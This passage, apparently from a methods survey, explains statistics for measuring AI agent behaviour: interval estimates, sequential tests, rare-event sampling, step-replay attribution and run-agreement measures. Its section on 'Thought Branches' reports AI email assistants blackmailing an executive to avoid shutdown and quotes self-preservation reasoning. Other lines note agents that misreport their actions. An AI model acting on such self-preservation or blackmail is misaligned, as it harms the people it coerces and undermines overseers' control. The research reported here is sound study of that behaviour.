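The interval is almost identical to Wilson's, but the distribution also gives probabilities that an ordinary confidence interval can't. For instance, it gives a 63 percent chance that the true probability of a refund is above 0.8, and an over 99.9 percent chance that it is above 0.5.

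*RESCUE* (2026), a method for testing alarms on robots, restores a saved state and runs a few branches from it to see whether the robot can still succeed. It uses a low quantile of the Bayesian posterior for the success probability instead of the raw success rate, so that a few lucky branches don't count as proof. Under a uniform prior, for example, three successes in three branches give a posterior mean of 0.80 but a 5 percent quantile of only 0.47. *RESCUE* uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives a little more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1.

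With several options, the equivalent is a Dirichlet prior, which Bowyer and colleagues implement by adding one to each count. That works well for a short list of options, but if the support agent has ten tools and never picks eight of them, adding one to each count lowers the estimated probability of a refund from 0.82 to 0.60. Adding 0.1 to each count instead gives 0.81. The choice of prior matters little with hundreds of draws, but here it changes the estimate by more than the sampling error.

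### Comparing two shares

Suppose the researcher changes the purchase date in the order lookup to 90 days ago, and refunds fall from 17 of 20 to 13 of 20. With uniform priors, there is about a 92 percent chance that the true probability of a refund fell. This is some evidence of a drop, but an ordinary 95 percent interval for the difference would include zero.

The number of draws per arm needed to detect a difference between true shares p₁ and p₂ is roughly

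n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 80 percent power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. For shares of 0.85 and 0.65, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.355 / 0.04, or about 70 draws per arm. With 20 per arm, the power is only about a third. Smaller differences require many more draws per arm, about 250 to tell 0.85 from 0.75 and about 900 to tell it from 0.80.

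*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this calculation and can also correct for multiple comparisons. The correction matters when a researcher tests many decision points in one run, because 20 tests at the 5 percent level will on average show one difference that isn't there.

### Draws that share a prefix

Independent draws from one prefix are enough to estimate the agent's choice probability at that prefix. But they provide little evidence about how it behaves in other disputes, or after looking up the order in a different way. A researcher averaging over many prefixes has to account for the similarity between draws from the same prefix.

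The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the prefix makes no difference and 1 if the prefix determines the choice. With m draws from each prefix, the effective number of independent draws is the total divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. If a support agent had the same correlation, 200 draws would be equivalent to about 34 independent draws if they were split across ten prefixes, and about 98 if they were split across 40. For a fixed total, using more prefixes therefore usually gives a more precise estimate than taking more draws from each.

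Extra draws from one prefix eventually add almost no precision to the average, because together they can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent draws, where ρ is the correlation between draws. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

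Sample-size calculations need the same correction. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored notes, would have needed 97 runs per group if the runs were independent, but needed 164 because several runs shared the same fact. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own probability. In their simulations of grouped data, only this method produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

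Shared reasoning can cause the same problem within a single prefix. Suppose a researcher samples five chains of reasoning at the refund decision and then draws four tool calls after each. If the reasoning usually determines the choice, those 20 calls contain little more information than five independent draws.

### Stopping early

Checking the interval after every draw and stopping once it excludes 0.5 makes a false finding of preference more likely, because each check is another chance for the interval to exclude 0.5 by luck. For an agent equally likely to choose either of two options, the Wilson interval wrongly excludes 0.5 about 4 percent of the time if it is checked once, after 20 draws, and 22 percent of the time if it is checked after each of the 20 draws.

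Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, describe a test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. It works like a series of bets. Start with one unit of money and, before each draw, stake half of it on a refund over an escalation. Each refund multiplies the money by 1.5 and each escalation multiplies it by 0.5. If refunds are no more likely than escalations, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. After 17 refunds and three escalations, the researcher has

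1.5¹⁷ × 0.5³ ≈ 123 units

That is strong evidence that refunds are more likely than escalations, regardless of when the researcher decided to stop. With no escalations, eight refunds would have been enough to pass 20 units.

The full method also allows for options that haven't appeared. Under its formula, an option that hasn't appeared in 20 draws could still have a probability of up to about 0.24. The method divides its 5 percent error allowance among three checks, which raises the target from 20 units to 60. The researcher must choose the option to test before seeing the draws, and success shows only that this option is the most likely.

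A related method gives an interval for the share itself. For each candidate probability q, compute

W(q) = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. The interval contains every q for which W(q) is below 20. For 17 of 20, it runs from 0.53 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 for Wilson. The extra width is the price of being able to stop at any time.

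Some valid stopping rules are too cautious to save any draws. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, derives one that can't stop before 53 unanimous draws, but the experiments allowed at most 20 per question. Another rule in the same paper can stop after nine but loses the guarantee. The minimum of 53 comes from the particular bounds Mouzouni combines. Other valid rules, such as the betting test, can stop sooner.

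*BARS* (2026) compares several rules for reducing the compute used in majority voting, including one that stops when the last few answers all match. This rule can be sensible for picking an answer, but it distorts an estimate of the choice share. If an agent's true share for its leading answer is 0.85, its first five runs will all give that answer about 44 percent of the time, and a researcher who stopped there would record a share of 1.

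Even with a valid interval, the observed share at the stopping point can be a biased estimate. To avoid this, the researcher can decide in advance to stop after the less common action has occurred a set number of times. If the researcher stops at the third escalation and it arrives on draw 20, the unbiased estimate of the escalation probability is (3 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 0.11, rather than the observed share of 0.15. Alternatively, the researcher can use early stopping to find the leading option, then take a fixed number of new draws to estimate its share.

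### Rare actions

The most important action may be one that never appears in the sample, such as refunding the wrong customer. If an action doesn't occur in n draws, a 95 percent upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound is 14 percent after 20 draws and 1 percent after 300. Reliably estimating a probability near 1 in 100,000 may take around a million ordinary samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

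Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much testing one response per request can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of them when it always took its top-scoring token, and at least one harmful response to 74 percent when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

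Their solution is importance sampling, which draws from an altered model that takes the rare action more often and then corrects for the alteration. For each response x, the weight is the original model's probability of writing x divided by the altered model's. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [P_original(xᵢ) / P_altered(xᵢ)] × hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if the response contains the rare action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the support agent refunds the wrong customer once in 1,000 draws, and an altered version does so once in five. If every such response has a weight of 0.005, then 500 draws from the altered version should contain about 100 mistakes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.005 / 500 = 0.001. Five hundred ordinary draws would have a 61 percent chance of containing none.

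Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a vector to the internal activations. Their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method can fail if the original model takes the action in some form that the altered model rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weights for those responses can be very large, so one response can dominate the estimate.

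Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause a batch of partly written responses, copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. They then adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. For example, if two of 100 partial responses look dangerous and each response has a weight of 0.01, the method could replace those two with 50 copies weighing 0.0004 each. If five of the copies end in the rare action and no other response does, the estimate is 0.002. The estimate is unbiased even if the researcher misjudges which responses look dangerous, but misjudging them makes it noisier.

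Both sets of experiments used text responses rather than agents with working tools. For an agent that reasons before acting, importance sampling requires the probability of every token the agent writes, including reasoning that commercial providers often hide. Copying a partly finished agent run also means copying its environment, which raises the same difficulties as replaying a run faithfully.

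## Finding the step at which a run becomes committed

Suppose the support agent looks up an order, writes that the customer is eligible for a refund when they aren't, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The refund call is the visible mistake, but the agent may have made it almost inevitable one step earlier, when it judged eligibility. The share of runs in which the agent makes each choice can't show this alone, because an agent can be undecided at a step that has no effect on the result.

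To find out where the outcome became fixed, a researcher can redraw the run's steps one at a time:

1. Restore the run as it was just before a chosen step.
2. Let the agent choose again at that step and continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often each outcome occurs.
4. Do the same at other steps and plot the outcome shares in order.

The plot shows how the likelihood of each outcome changed during the run. Steps along a flat stretch made little difference, while a jump means that the step just before it mattered. After the point of commitment, nearly all continuations end the way the original run did.

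### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a chain of causes and scores the final outcome from 0 to 1 with a function the user supplies. The researcher changes one link in the chain, and the agent then makes every later decision again.

Each of the tool's five interventions answers a different question about the wrong refund:

| Intervention at a step | Question it answers |
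|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Might the agent have avoided the mistake by choosing again? |
| Force a particular action | Would escalating here have prevented it? |
| Replace a tool result | Would the agent have refused if the order had looked older? |
| Edit the history | Did a sentence in the customer's message cause it? |
| Swap the model | Would another model have avoided it from here? |

Shah uses the first intervention to assign blame. The tool keeps every action before the chosen step, redraws that step, and runs the agent forward many times. The step's effect is the difference between the observed outcome and the share of continuations that end badly, which Shah calls a contrastive estimate. It comes with a Wilson interval for the share and a bootstrap interval for the difference. The bootstrap interval shows how much the estimate varies across repeated resamples of the observed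 results.

Finding the commitment step is difficult because redrawing any step also redraws every later one. Suppose the support agent misjudges eligibility 30 percent of the time, regardless of how it looks up the order. After misjudging, it issues the refund 95 percent of the time and otherwise escalates. It never refunds a customer it considers ineligible. From the start of the task, the chance of a wrong refund is therefore 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285.

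| Chance of a wrong refund | Order lookup | Eligibility judgement | Refund call |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent redraws this step | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.95 |
| If the researcher keeps this step | 0.285 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Effect compared with the observed run | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.05 |
| Change from keeping the step | 0 | 0.665 | 0.05 |

The lookup does not affect the outcome, but its measured effect is as large as that of the eligibility judgement because redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance to judge eligibility. Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by selecting the latest step whose bootstrap interval excludes zero. With 20 continuations per step, redrawing the refund call would typically produce about one escalation, so its interval would include zero and the rule would correctly select the eligibility judgement.

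The last row of the table shows another solution. Keeping one step and continuing is the same as redrawing the next one, so the researcher can subtract the values of neighbouring points on the plot without extra runs. These differences add up to the total effect: 0 + 0.665 + 0.05 = 0.715.

Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step system whose middle step decided the outcome. The rule selected that step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect. The test is a useful check of the method, but it doesn't show how many continuations a real agent would need.

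### When two mistakes cause a failure together

Some failures need more than one mistake. Suppose the agent issues a wrong refund only if it misreads the purchase date and also overlooks a rule in the refund policy. The mistakes are independent, and each has a probability of 0.3. The recorded run contains both. If the agent redraws both steps, the chance of a wrong refund is 0.3² = 0.09, so the two steps have a total effect of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

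The two obvious ways to divide this total both produce shares that don't add up to it. If the researcher keeps one mistake and redraws the other, the chance of a wrong refund falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step seems responsible for 0.7 and the shares add up to 1.4. If the researcher instead starts with both steps redrawn and restores one mistake, the chance rises from 0.09 to 0.3, so each step seems responsible for only 0.21 and the shares add up to 0.42.

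The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the researcher could restore the steps. Here each of the two steps gets (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455, for a total of 0.91. Shah planted a failure with the same total effect in an artificial system that also had a third, irrelevant step. The tool estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909.

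The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second mistake, since that is the last step at which choosing again could have prevented the refund. This correctly identifies when the run became committed, but it is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

Shapley values take many runs to estimate. A ten-step run has 1,024 possible sets of steps to keep, so Shah samples random orders instead of trying them all. The tool also runs new continuations each time the same set comes up, because reusing a stored result would make the error bars too narrow.

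With real agents, a Shapley value may also depend on some runs that the agent would never produce by itself, because a set can keep a late action while redrawing an earlier one. For example, if the agent looks up a different order this time, the recorded refund call may refer to an order it never opened.

### Forking paths and thought anchors

The step-by-step method was first developed for ordinary text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, analysed answers from GPT-3.5 one token at a time. At each position, they took every next token with a probability of at least 5 percent and generated 30 continuations from each. They weighted the final answers by the model's probabilities, then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the resulting curve.

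In one example, a question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, when the model began to write "Mia Sara". From then on, the outcomes were concentrated on that wrong answer. Other forks occurred at seemingly unimportant tokens, such as an opening parenthesis. The share of answers with at least one detected change ranged from zero on a coin-flip puzzle to 63 percent on a task of joining the last letters of names. The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that researchers might one day predict forks from a model's internal activations, without sampling.

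In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied sentences instead of tokens, sampling 100 continuations for each. Their 20 solutions, half of them correct, covered ten mathematics problems and averaged 144 sentences. They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, which often just carried out an existing plan.

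One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. The model first leaned towards the wrong answer, 20, and its expected accuracy fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed this rise because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

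If the researcher leaves out redraws that mean the same as the original choice, the rest show whether a different choice would have helped, rather than whether choosing again would have. Suppose the support agent misjudges eligibility 99 percent of the time. Redrawing the judgement almost never prevents the refund, so the run looks committed from the start. But if the researcher forces the opposite judgement, the agent may refuse the refund every time. The point of commitment therefore depends on the agent's own tendencies, and a person may still be able to step in after it.

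### Ideas that come back

A model can also repeat an idea a few sentences after a researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this with a measure called resilience. After redrawing a sentence, they search the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they redraw from there and search again. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until no close match appears. They then measure the sentence's effect using only the continuations in which the idea never reappears.

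The researchers applied the method to four models in a blackmail scenario, where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any type and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them also had very little effect on the final response. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For two outcomes near an even split, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points (using natural logarithms). Sentences that made plans had larger effects.

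This is good evidence that the sentences had little effect, but weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was a motive. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so they could have influenced the plan without the model stating a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues call the finding a null result and acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not match its internal processing.

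### Why the model's own text works better

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from other models or runs. For comparison, they had the model generate many next sentences at the same point and selected those with the intended meaning.

The handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, whereas the models' own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This is partly because the models ignored unsuitable text. They continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4 percent of insertions of their own sentences.

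A sentence generated in context fits the text before it. When a model was considering a far-fetched scheme to obtain a passcode, the generated sentence "However, that's speculative" was a direct objection to the scheme. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a plain statement of fact, and the model carried on. Choosing insertions using the model's token probabilities didn't close the gap with generated sentences.

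Mathematics was an exception, where the models ignored 32.3 percent of their own sentences but only 9.2 percent of the handwritten ones, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on context. The advantage of a model's own text may be limited to some tasks. But an agent's decisions about refunds look more like the blackmail scenario than like algebra, so forcing an action or editing a message could easily understate how much a step matters. Redraws avoid this problem because the agent produces every action itself.

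### Runs that fail gradually

A run can become committed gradually, without a turning point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and collected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. The longer the part they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it.

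Coding agents can fail gradually too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 15,576 continuations to estimate the chance of success from successive steps of 47 failed attempts at software tasks. It calls a failure a cliff if a single drop in that chance accounts for at least half of the total of all drops along the run, and erosion otherwise. An eroding run still reaches a point where success is very unlikely, but the step at that point may have lowered the chance no more than several earlier steps did.

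The researchers also asked four language models to read each transcript and mark the first mistake. Of 162 marked steps, only seven fell within the interval containing the largest drop. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps directly and found no drop at 64 of them. About two-thirds of the marked steps were in eroding runs, where a single step can't describe the failure well.

The measured curves were more useful than a judge's labels for deciding when to restart a failing run. At some point in such a run, starting over offers a better chance of success than continuing, even with fewer steps left. When Shen and colleagues used the curves to choose that point, the estimated success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at the step a judge had labeled didn't improve success.

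### Do repeated measurements agree?

Many of the jumps in a plot made from few continuations are sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated up to 1,000 continuations per token and found that the curves became smooth except at a few genuine forks. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws. With 30 continuations per position, pooling neighbouring positions between forks worked about as well as generating 3.3 times as many continuations. Skipping positions is risky because the error near forks more than doubled when they sampled every 16 tokens instead of every four.

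An agent's run has fewer steps than a text has tokens, so there are fewer neighbours to pool. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested how well replay results reproduce in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. The study took four steps from each of 43 runs, 172 in total. At each step, Zhang ran 16 continuations after forcing the agent's original action and 16 after forcing each of four alternatives. A step's effect was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

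Zhang then repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. The two sets of results contained 43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between banks | 0.736 | 0.554 to 0.835 |
| Spearman correlation between banks | 0.330 | 0.134 to 0.517 |
| Effects distinguishable from zero, first bank | 1 of 172 | – |
| Effects distinguishable from zero, second bank | 3 of 172 | – |

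Increasing the number of continuations per action in the first bank from one to 16 raised the Pearson correlation from 0.236 to 0.736, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.236 to 0.330. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, so a few large effects can dominate it. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values. The gap most likely arose because the same few large effects appeared in both banks, but the order of the many small ones differed.

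The order of steps within a single run matters more for finding a point of commitment, and the two banks agreed better on that order. They ranked 103 of the 150 pairs of steps without a tie in either bank the same way. But another 108 pairs had a tie in at least one bank, so the data often couldn't rank two steps.

Few effects were resolved, partly because Zhang's intervals are conservative. Zhang computes a separate exact interval for each of the five actions and combines their extremes, which gave a median width of 0.589 in the second bank. If every action had a 5 percent success rate, a standard approximation would give a width of about 0.24, although that approximation is unreliable with so few successes. Even that interval would be too wide to resolve most effects of a few percentage points.

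The success rate also had little room to fall, because in the 30 runs that had originally failed, repeating the agent's recorded action led to success only about 4 percent of the time. Shen and colleagues used a similar number of continuations per run, 331 on average compared with 320 in each of Zhang's banks, but they chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts and concentrated their continuations around apparent drops. Even so, they fully confirmed the largest drop in only 13 of 47 runs.

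Zhang's experiment also shows why rescuing a run from a step doesn't prove that the step mattered more than others. One method picked the step at which the agent had given its action the lowest probability, then used the first bank to choose the best alternative there. In the second bank, this alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. But the method beat the same procedure at randomly chosen steps by only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3.

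### What this means for the point-of-commitment rule

Zhang compared forced actions, so the audit doesn't directly test Causal Agent Replay, but it shows what could happen with a rule that selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Only three effects in the second bank had such intervals, so at least 40 of the 43 runs would have no point of commitment among the tested steps. In the first bank, at least 42 runs would have none. Those runs weren't necessarily committed from the start, because an interval that includes zero can also include a large effect. A small sample therefore tends to put the point of commitment too early.

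A large sample can place the commitment step too late. If the researcher treats the observed failure as fixed and runs at least 20 continuations, a simple bootstrap interval excludes zero once four of them end well, even if there are 1,000. In the earlier example, the agent avoids the wrong refund 5 percent of the time when it redraws the refund call. With 20 continuations, the chance that at least four avoid it is under 2 percent, so the rule selects the eligibility judgement. With 100 continuations, the chance is 74 percent, so the rule will usually select the refund call instead, even though the agent hasn't changed.

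Comparing neighbouring steps avoids part of this problem, but making many comparisons can produce false effects. With 20 irrelevant steps after the true point of commitment and independent 95 percent intervals, the chance of at least one false effect is 64 percent. Because the rule takes the latest step that shows an effect, a single false effect among these steps makes the estimated point of commitment too late.

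Shen and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their "point of no return" is the first step from which the upper confidence bound on the chance of success stays at or below 15 percent for the rest of the run. If all 16 continuations from a step fail, that step meets the limit, because the one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound is 14.5 percent. The definition requires evidence that success has become unlikely, so a small sample can't produce a point of no return by default. All 47 of their failed runs had a point of no return. However, the 15 percent limit is a choice, and an agent past that point may still occasionally succeed.

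A researcher can combine the two approaches by choosing a minimum effect in advance, such as ten percentage points, and reporting both the last step at which redrawing clearly improves the outcome by at least that much and the first step from which the data rule out an improvement of that size for the rest of the run. The point of commitment lies between these steps, and more continuations should narrow the gap. The refund call in the example has a true effect of only five points, so it would not meet a ten-point minimum however many times the agent redrew it. The researcher should confirm both steps with new continuations, as in Zhang's second bank.

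## Measuring agreement between whole runs

Whole runs are harder to compare than single choices, because once two runs diverge, the agent no longer faces the same situation in both. Suppose the support agent is equally likely to start by looking up the order or by reading the refund policy, and always does the other next. Two runs that differ at step 1 must also differ at step 2, so a step-by-step comparison would count two disagreements, although the agent was undecided only once. After step 2, the agent has the same information in both runs, and its next actions are comparable again. Ma and colleagues point out that actions at the same step can respond to different situations, and that the same situation can arise at different steps.

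### Six measures applied to three runs

Suppose a customer qualifies for a $40 refund and the agent handles the dispute three times.

| Run | Actions | Closing message |
|---|---|---|
| A | Look up order, read policy, refund | "Your refund is on its way." |
| B | Read policy, look up order, look up order again, refund | "I've refunded your order." |
| C | Look up order, read policy, escalate | "A colleague will contact you." |

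The next table scores each pair of runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete agreement.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same final answer, word for word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same action sequence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit similarity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Overlap of action sets | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of action frequencies | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
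| Judge's verdict on the outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of runs that give the same final answer. Exact matching works poorly when answers are sentences. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, fewer than 5 percent of closing messages matched word for word. An agent can also misstate what it did in its closing message, for example by reporting a refund it never issued.

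If the task has a pass mark, a researcher can compare whether the runs succeed instead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 for an even split. Runs A and B succeed and run C fails, so the score is 0.11. Small samples inflate the score. With the paper's five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true score is 0.

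For k runs, Mehta's count of distinct action sequences is the size of the set {σ₁, …, σₖ}, where σᵢ is the sequence of actions in run i. The count here is three, the maximum, and run B's extra lookup adds as much to it as run C's failure to give a refund. The count is also uninformative for long runs. If two runs have an independent 0.9 probability of matching at each of 20 steps, they match at all 20 only 12 percent of the time.

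Edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of tool names into the other, and the similarity is

1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

Turning run A into run B takes two edits, inserting a policy reading at the start and replacing the later one with a lookup, so their similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Turning run A into run C takes one replacement, so their similarity is 0.67. By this measure, run A is closer to run C, which refused the refund, than to run B, which gave it as run A did.

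Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, also compare the sets of tools that two runs use. The overlap is

|S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

or the number of tools in both runs divided by the number in either. Runs A and B use the same three tools, so they score 1. But a run that refunded the customer five times would also score 1 against run A, because repetition doesn't change the set.

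Action frequencies do reflect repetition. Let q and q′ be the shares of each action in two runs, and let H be entropy in bits. The similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

1 − [H((q + q′)/2) − (H(q) + H(q′))/2]

Run A divides its actions equally among three tools, while half of run B's actions are lookups, so the two runs score 0.98. The measure ignores order, so a run that gave the refund first and read the policy afterwards could score 1 against run A.

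Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that runs agreed much more on action frequencies than on action sequences. They call this a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar actions but vary the order. Some of the gap probably comes from the formulas used to score agreement. Two runs that differ only by one repeated lookup can score 0.98 on frequencies and 0.75 on edit similarity.

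These three measures usually compare only tool names, so their scores would be the same if run B had refunded $4 instead of $40. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* therefore scores arguments separately, by pairing calls with the same step number and averaging the overlap of their arguments. With this method, one extra call at the start of a run misaligns every later pair.

The last measure uses a second language model to judge whether two transcripts reached the same outcome for the task. The score is the share of pairs judged to match. A correct judge would match runs A and B despite their different routes, but because it compares only outcomes, its verdict can't show that one run skipped the policy. Two runs with the same mistake can also count as agreeing, because the judge doesn't check whether the outcome is correct.

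Bouchard and Chauhan checked their judge against the final state of the database for 1,365 pairs of runs. The judge was right about 88 percent of the pairs it called equivalent, and it found 93 percent of the pairs that were equivalent. At least one run in every pair had reached the correct state, so the check doesn't show how well the judge compares two failures. Bouchard and Chauhan also compare every sampled run with a single reference run, and the choice of reference can change the score in small samples. Here, the judge's score is 0.5 with run A as the reference and 0 with run C.

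### Comparing actions in the same situation

GraphACM, the method of Ma and colleagues, compares what runs do when they reach the same situation, even if they reach it at different steps:

1. Run the task several times from the same starting point.
2. Describe each state by the condition of the environment and what the agent has learned so far. Merge states with identical descriptions, which turns the runs into paths through one graph.
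3. At each state that two or more runs reach, calculate the share of pairs of runs that take the same action next. If a run returns to a state, use its last action there. If only one run reaches a state, score it 0.
4. Multiply each state's agreement by the number of runs that reached it, add up the results, and divide by the total number of actions in all runs.

As a formula, the final score is

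S = Σ nᵥSᵥ / ΣTᵢ

where nᵥ is the number of runs that act from state v, Sᵥ is their agreement there, and Tᵢ is the number of actions in run i. Here is the calculation for the support agent:

| What the agent has read | Next action | Agreement | Runs × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and C look up the order, B reads the policy | 1/3 | 1 |
| The order | A and C read the policy | 1 | 2 |
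| The policy | B looks up the order | 0 | 0 |
| Both | A and B refund, C escalates | 1/3 | 1 |

The total is 4, and the runs contain ten actions, so the score is 0.4. The rows are more informative than the total because they show that the agent was undecided about what to read first, which did no harm, and, once it had read everything, about whether to give a refund.

In one of Ma and colleagues' household tasks, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Ten successful runs contained 60 actions in total, which merged into 11 states. The agreement of 0.44 mentioned earlier comes from the start of this task, where the runs split five to five. Each group of five contains ten matching pairs, so 20 of the 45 pairs match. Agreement was 0.60 after the agent looked around and 0.80 at the first counter. In all ten runs, the agent then reached a second counter and took the same actions from there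 to the end.

Ma and colleagues connect agreement at a state to its order-two Rényi entropy, a measure of spread that depends on the squares of the probabilities:

H₂ = −log₂ Σ pᵢ²

The sum is the match probability from earlier, so the expected agreement is 2 to the power −H₂. Squaring gives rare actions very little weight. If the agent refunds with probability 0.85 and otherwise escalates, H₂ is 0.42 bits. If it instead divides the remaining 0.15 equally among 15 different actions, H₂ rises only to 0.47, while ordinary entropy almost doubles from 0.61 to 1.20. GraphACM therefore barely distinguishes an agent with one alternative from an agent with many. Agreement in a small sample is only a rough guide to H₂. For example, a sample of choices between two options can have an agreement of 0.44, which corresponds to 1.17 bits, although H₂ can't exceed 1 bit with two options.

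The score depends heavily on how the researcher merges states. If the description of a state includes the order in which the agent read things, run B no longer shares a state with the other runs after the start, and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the description covers only the order database and leaves out what the agent has read, all the states before the refund or escalation merge into one, and the score is 0.1.

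Ma and colleagues wrote a different description for each environment. The description for the household simulation includes the agent's location, the object it is holding, the commands available and the objects it has moved. The one for a simulated shop includes the current page, the selected options and the pages the agent has opened. The model still has its full transcript, which can differ between runs that share a merged state. Agreement at such a state therefore averages over several prefixes, and can be low even if the agent is decisive at each one.

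GraphACM also lowers the score when a run repeats an action. Three identical copies of run B would score 0.75 instead of 1, because the method counts the repeated lookup in the total number of actions but not in the agreement.

### How well GraphACM predicts success

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 200 tasks in WebShop, the simulated shop, and 168 tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code. Three models, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini, attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1. A task counted as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success, averaged over the models.

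| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| Argument agreement by step number | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Number of distinct sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |

Argument agreement was the best of the six earlier agreement measures in the test, but GraphACM scored higher. The 95 percent interval for GraphACM's average was 0.79 to 0.84, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for argument agreement. Most of the advantage comes from ALFWorld, where GraphACM leads by more than 18 points, compared with three or four on the other benchmarks.

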